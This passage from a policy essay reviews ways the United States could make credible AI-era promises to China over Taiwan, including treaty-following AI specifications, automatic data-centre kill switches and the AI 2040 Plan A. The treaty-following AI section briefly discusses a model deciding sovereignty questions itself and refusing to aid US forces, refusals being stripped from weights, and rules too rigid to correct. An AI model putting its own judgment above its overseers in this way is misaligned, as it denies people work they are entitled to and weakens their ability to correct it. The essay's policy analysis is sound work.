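Chinese inspectors would want to examine the software, but Washington would be reluctant to show it to the armed forces the weapons were designed to fight, because China might learn how to switch the weapons off by feeding them a false position. The United States could also remove the limits later, build a second set of weapons without them, or attack with the bombers and submarines it already had. Patell and Guest therefore say that limited weapons would have to make up a large part of the whole arsenal.

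Even if the limits worked perfectly, they would only give Beijing less reason to fear an attack on the mainland, the danger that concerns Patell and Guest. Beijing could still fear that a well-defended Taiwan would declare independence, so Washington would need to make a separate promise about the island's status.

### AI systems trained to respect treaties

AI developers write documents, often called model specifications, that set out how a system should behave, and then train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, an idea close to the "treaty-following AI" that the legal scholars Maas and Olasunkanmi have described. A system trained this way would refuse to help plan an attack that broke a treaty. Patell and Guest list the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué among the existing American pledges to respect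 sovereignty.

The second example shows the difficulty with Taiwan, because the two governments did not agree in that communiqué on who was sovereign over the island. An AI told only to respect sovereignty would have to decide that question itself. If it adopted Beijing's view, it might refuse to help American forces during an invasion. The specification would have to name particular acts instead. For example, it could forbid help with a secret campaign to bring about a declaration of independence but allow help with the island's defence.

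Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply, so Beijing would have to check that the version in use was the one it had inspected. Washington could also get around the rules by secretly training another model. Special hardware might one day enforce limits on what a system could do, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

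They think a specification would have some value even if Washington could get round it. If changing the text required a public process, Beijing would at least get a warning. Making the rules impossible to change would be a stronger guarantee but a more dangerous one, because people could not correct the AI if it turned out to be faulty.

### Penalties that start automatically

The 2015 Iran agreement contained a penalty of this kind. A party could complain to the UN Security Council that another party was seriously failing to comply, and UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, but it could not use its veto to protect a country accused of cheating from their return.

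Patell and Guest imagine applying a similar rule to a dominant state's own assets. In their simplest example, a switch cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect a US first strike. A milder rule for Taiwan might lock the chips held abroad for six months if Washington recognised the island as independent. Everyone could verify a formal recognition, while evidence of a secret military operation would be much easier to dispute or fake.

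The Iranian case shows that states can dispute even an "automatic" penalty. In 2020, two years after the United States left the agreement, Washington tried to start the procedure itself, and most of the Council said it no longer had the right. When Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, China and Russia refused to recognise the result. A penalty built into a machine would not need the Council's cooperation, but the United States could avoid it by building new data centres outside the system. Patell and Guest suggest that building them could itself trigger the penalty, but this would require someone to detect them.

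A switch on military data centres would be the most dangerous of these devices for Taiwan. China could attack the island, fake evidence of an American first strike and use the switch to shut down American AI just as the fighting began. A penalty on trade or civilian computing would leave Washington better able to fight, but a dominant United States could also bear it more easily.

### What Washington could do sooner

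Patell and Guest admit that deposits, restricted weapons and automatic penalties are far outside normal security policy, and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today. They also describe more ordinary measures, none of which would be enough alone. Washington could appoint officials with a record of restraint, talk regularly with Beijing about how it would use AI, and tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes.

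Congress could also require a president to consult it before a first strike. The law would need to cover attacks by AI-guided weapons, which might involve no troops and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders under "extraordinary circumstances". The law would also need an exception for responding to a Chinese attack, because consultation could delay Taiwan's defence.

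Some steps meant to reassure Beijing could frighten it. If Washington announced new rules for weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States had a reliable way to make commitments, rivals might press it for promises it should not make. They regard respect for a rival's sovereignty as a reasonable demand. A promise on Taiwan is less clearly reasonable, because it could restrict the choices of people who are not party to it. They answer the objection that the United States would be conceding too much by arguing that restraint serves American interests if it prevents a terrible war. That argument justifies reassuring China about its survival, but how far it justifies concessions on Taiwan depends on how likely such a war is.

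### Why doubt in Beijing could help

Patell and Guest are fairly pessimistic about their hardest case, in which a rival is sure that the United States will dominate and will want to trample it. They think the real situation is probably easier. Beijing may doubt that AI can produce such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would abuse it. Beijing might also expect to catch up, and then a promise would only have to last until it did.

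Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI will shift power far enough for Washington to break its word safely, and a 50% chance that Washington would then break it. The overall risk of a broken promise is 25%, below the 39% that Beijing could accept in the worked example. If Beijing were certain of the shift and its trust in Washington were unchanged, the risk would be 50% and Beijing would fight.

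This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's finding that uncertainty can cause preventive war, because the kind of uncertainty matters. General doubt about whether AI will ever matter that much makes Beijing calmer, while a specific suspicion that Washington is hiding a breakthrough makes it more afraid. Washington would want to reduce that suspicion without boasting about what its AI could do.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, doubts that reassurance is the main problem. It criticises the 2026 US National Defense Strategy for claiming that a "decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans and that China can accept. It argues that Washington cannot decide for China which terms are acceptable, and that China's leaders are investing in forces for goals fundamentally opposed to American ones, including an invasion of Taiwan. If that is right,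 better commitment devices would make US promises more credible without making Beijing want what they offer.

### Making the offer earlier and in smaller pieces

Washington could avoid part of the power shift problem by making its offer before its lead matured. It would have less to gain from cheating then, and Beijing would have more ways to punish it. Both governments could also set up inspections and deposits while neither was sure of winning. Washington would still have to keep its promise as its power grew. It would also get less in return for an early offer, which is why advocates of a US lead prefer to wait.

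Small steps reduce what either side can gain by cheating at once. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the US–China race as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. In that game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The paper models repeated play separately, because players who will meet again have something to lose by cheating.

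A bargain divided into ten exchanges illustrates the difference. In each exchange, each side gives up something it values at 1 and receives something it values at 2, so completing all ten leaves each side with a gain of 10. A side that takes the first concession and gives nothing back gains only 2, because the exchanges then stop. Cheating leaves a side better off than cooperating only in the last exchange. But if both sides expect cheating then, they can have reason to cheat in the exchange before it, and so on back to the first, so it is better not to fix a final exchange.

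Washington might postpone one notification of an arms sale to Taiwan for three months in return for fewer Chinese military flights near the island during that time. If China increased the flights again, Washington would send the notification. Taiwan would risk only a short delay. Small exchanges like this would work less well if the American lead kept growing, because Washington would need each new concession from Beijing less than the last.

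### Leaving China able to retaliate

The United States could also promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might limit its defences against Chinese missiles and refrain from using AI to hunt Chinese missile submarines. Beijing would then rely partly on its own nuclear forces for protection, even if American intentions changed. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to preserve stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

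IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes, much as Fearon does, that disarming a nuclear power would be very hard even with superintelligent AI. If AI improved over months or years, China would probably have time to respond. Washington might therefore give up little by making the promise, since it probably could not disarm China anyway. But American policy has been moving in the opposite direction. In May 2025 Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile shield intended to protect the whole United States.

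Under this promise, the United States could still defend Taiwan, although doing so would remain very risky. The promise would also do little to reassure Beijing about the island's status. China's ability to destroy American cities could deter an attack on Beijing, but threatening to use it would be a clumsy response to a new American diplomatic office in Taipei.

### Two plans for a race without a decisive winner

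In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He is responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. Mazarr finds that threat hard to believe because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when the other's progress had become dangerous enough to justify an attack.

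Mazarr accepts that promises alone won't work because there is too little trust. He would add better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, with governments dispersing and protecting their data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them.

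His plan depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country suddenly gains control. A Taiwan settlement would then avoid the large, rapid shift in power that makes promises hardest to believe. If the shift were sudden, making American data centres resilient to Chinese sabotage would also remove one of Beijing's ways of slowing the US lead without fighting over Taiwan.

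Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also emphasizes resilience, but it would not restrict the pace of AI development. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They warn that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would put American security at serious risk.

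Both plans would help Beijing mainly by making an American monopoly less likely or less useful. But neither would stop Washington from defending Taiwan, and countering Chinese weapons might strengthen that defence. Chinese planners might also have trouble telling whether a new American system was meant to counter a Chinese weapon or to extend the American lead.

### AI 2040: Plan A

A more radical way to avoid the commitment problem is to prevent either country from racing ahead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

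The two governments first declare their AI chips and pause the training of new models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of large data centres. Training then resumes in data centres that both governments can inspect, and companies must share their research methods. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate.

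The plan also limits differences in growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The two governments would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that both could monitor.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country also builds new data centres within reach of the other's forces, as a guarantee that it will keep the deal. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own computers there before they arrived. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It resembles the escrow proposed by Patell and Guest, except that both countries put up a deposit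 and neither needs a neutral judge to enforce it.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes except bargaining between the two leaders, which is also a weakness. Either government might also threaten the data centres over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan. A country that depended less on AI could try to win a crisis over the island by threatening to destroy both sides' computers.

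The essay also doubts that China would feel it needed such an intrusive deal, since China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement, and that Washington would become more interested if China caught up. The National Institute for Public Policy, though hostile to Chinese aims, thinks Beijing already strongly favors international arms control on AI.

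Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees Washington as the main difficulty for the AI 2040 plan. He argues that the plan would give China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions American politicians would be least willing to make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a longer halt, accepts that it would give up the American lead but argues that racing is more dangerous. An advocate of a US lead could not support either plan without abandoning the idea of bargaining from strength.

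The AI Futures Project does not claim that success is likely. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, warns that if the deal collapsed, the race afterwards would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Davidson adds that a country that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost at once by using the software techniques the deal had banned.

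Friedman would start with narrower obligations, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for particular dangers, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. These would not remove the American lead, but they could show whether the two governments could keep a small agreement before attempting one that covered the world's chips.

Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as minor complications. The plan's controls begin in the chip factories, where both governments would send inspectors to see who received the chips. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so Beijing would be sending officials to an island it claims but does not govern. Taipei would first have to decide whether to let them in and what to ask for in return.
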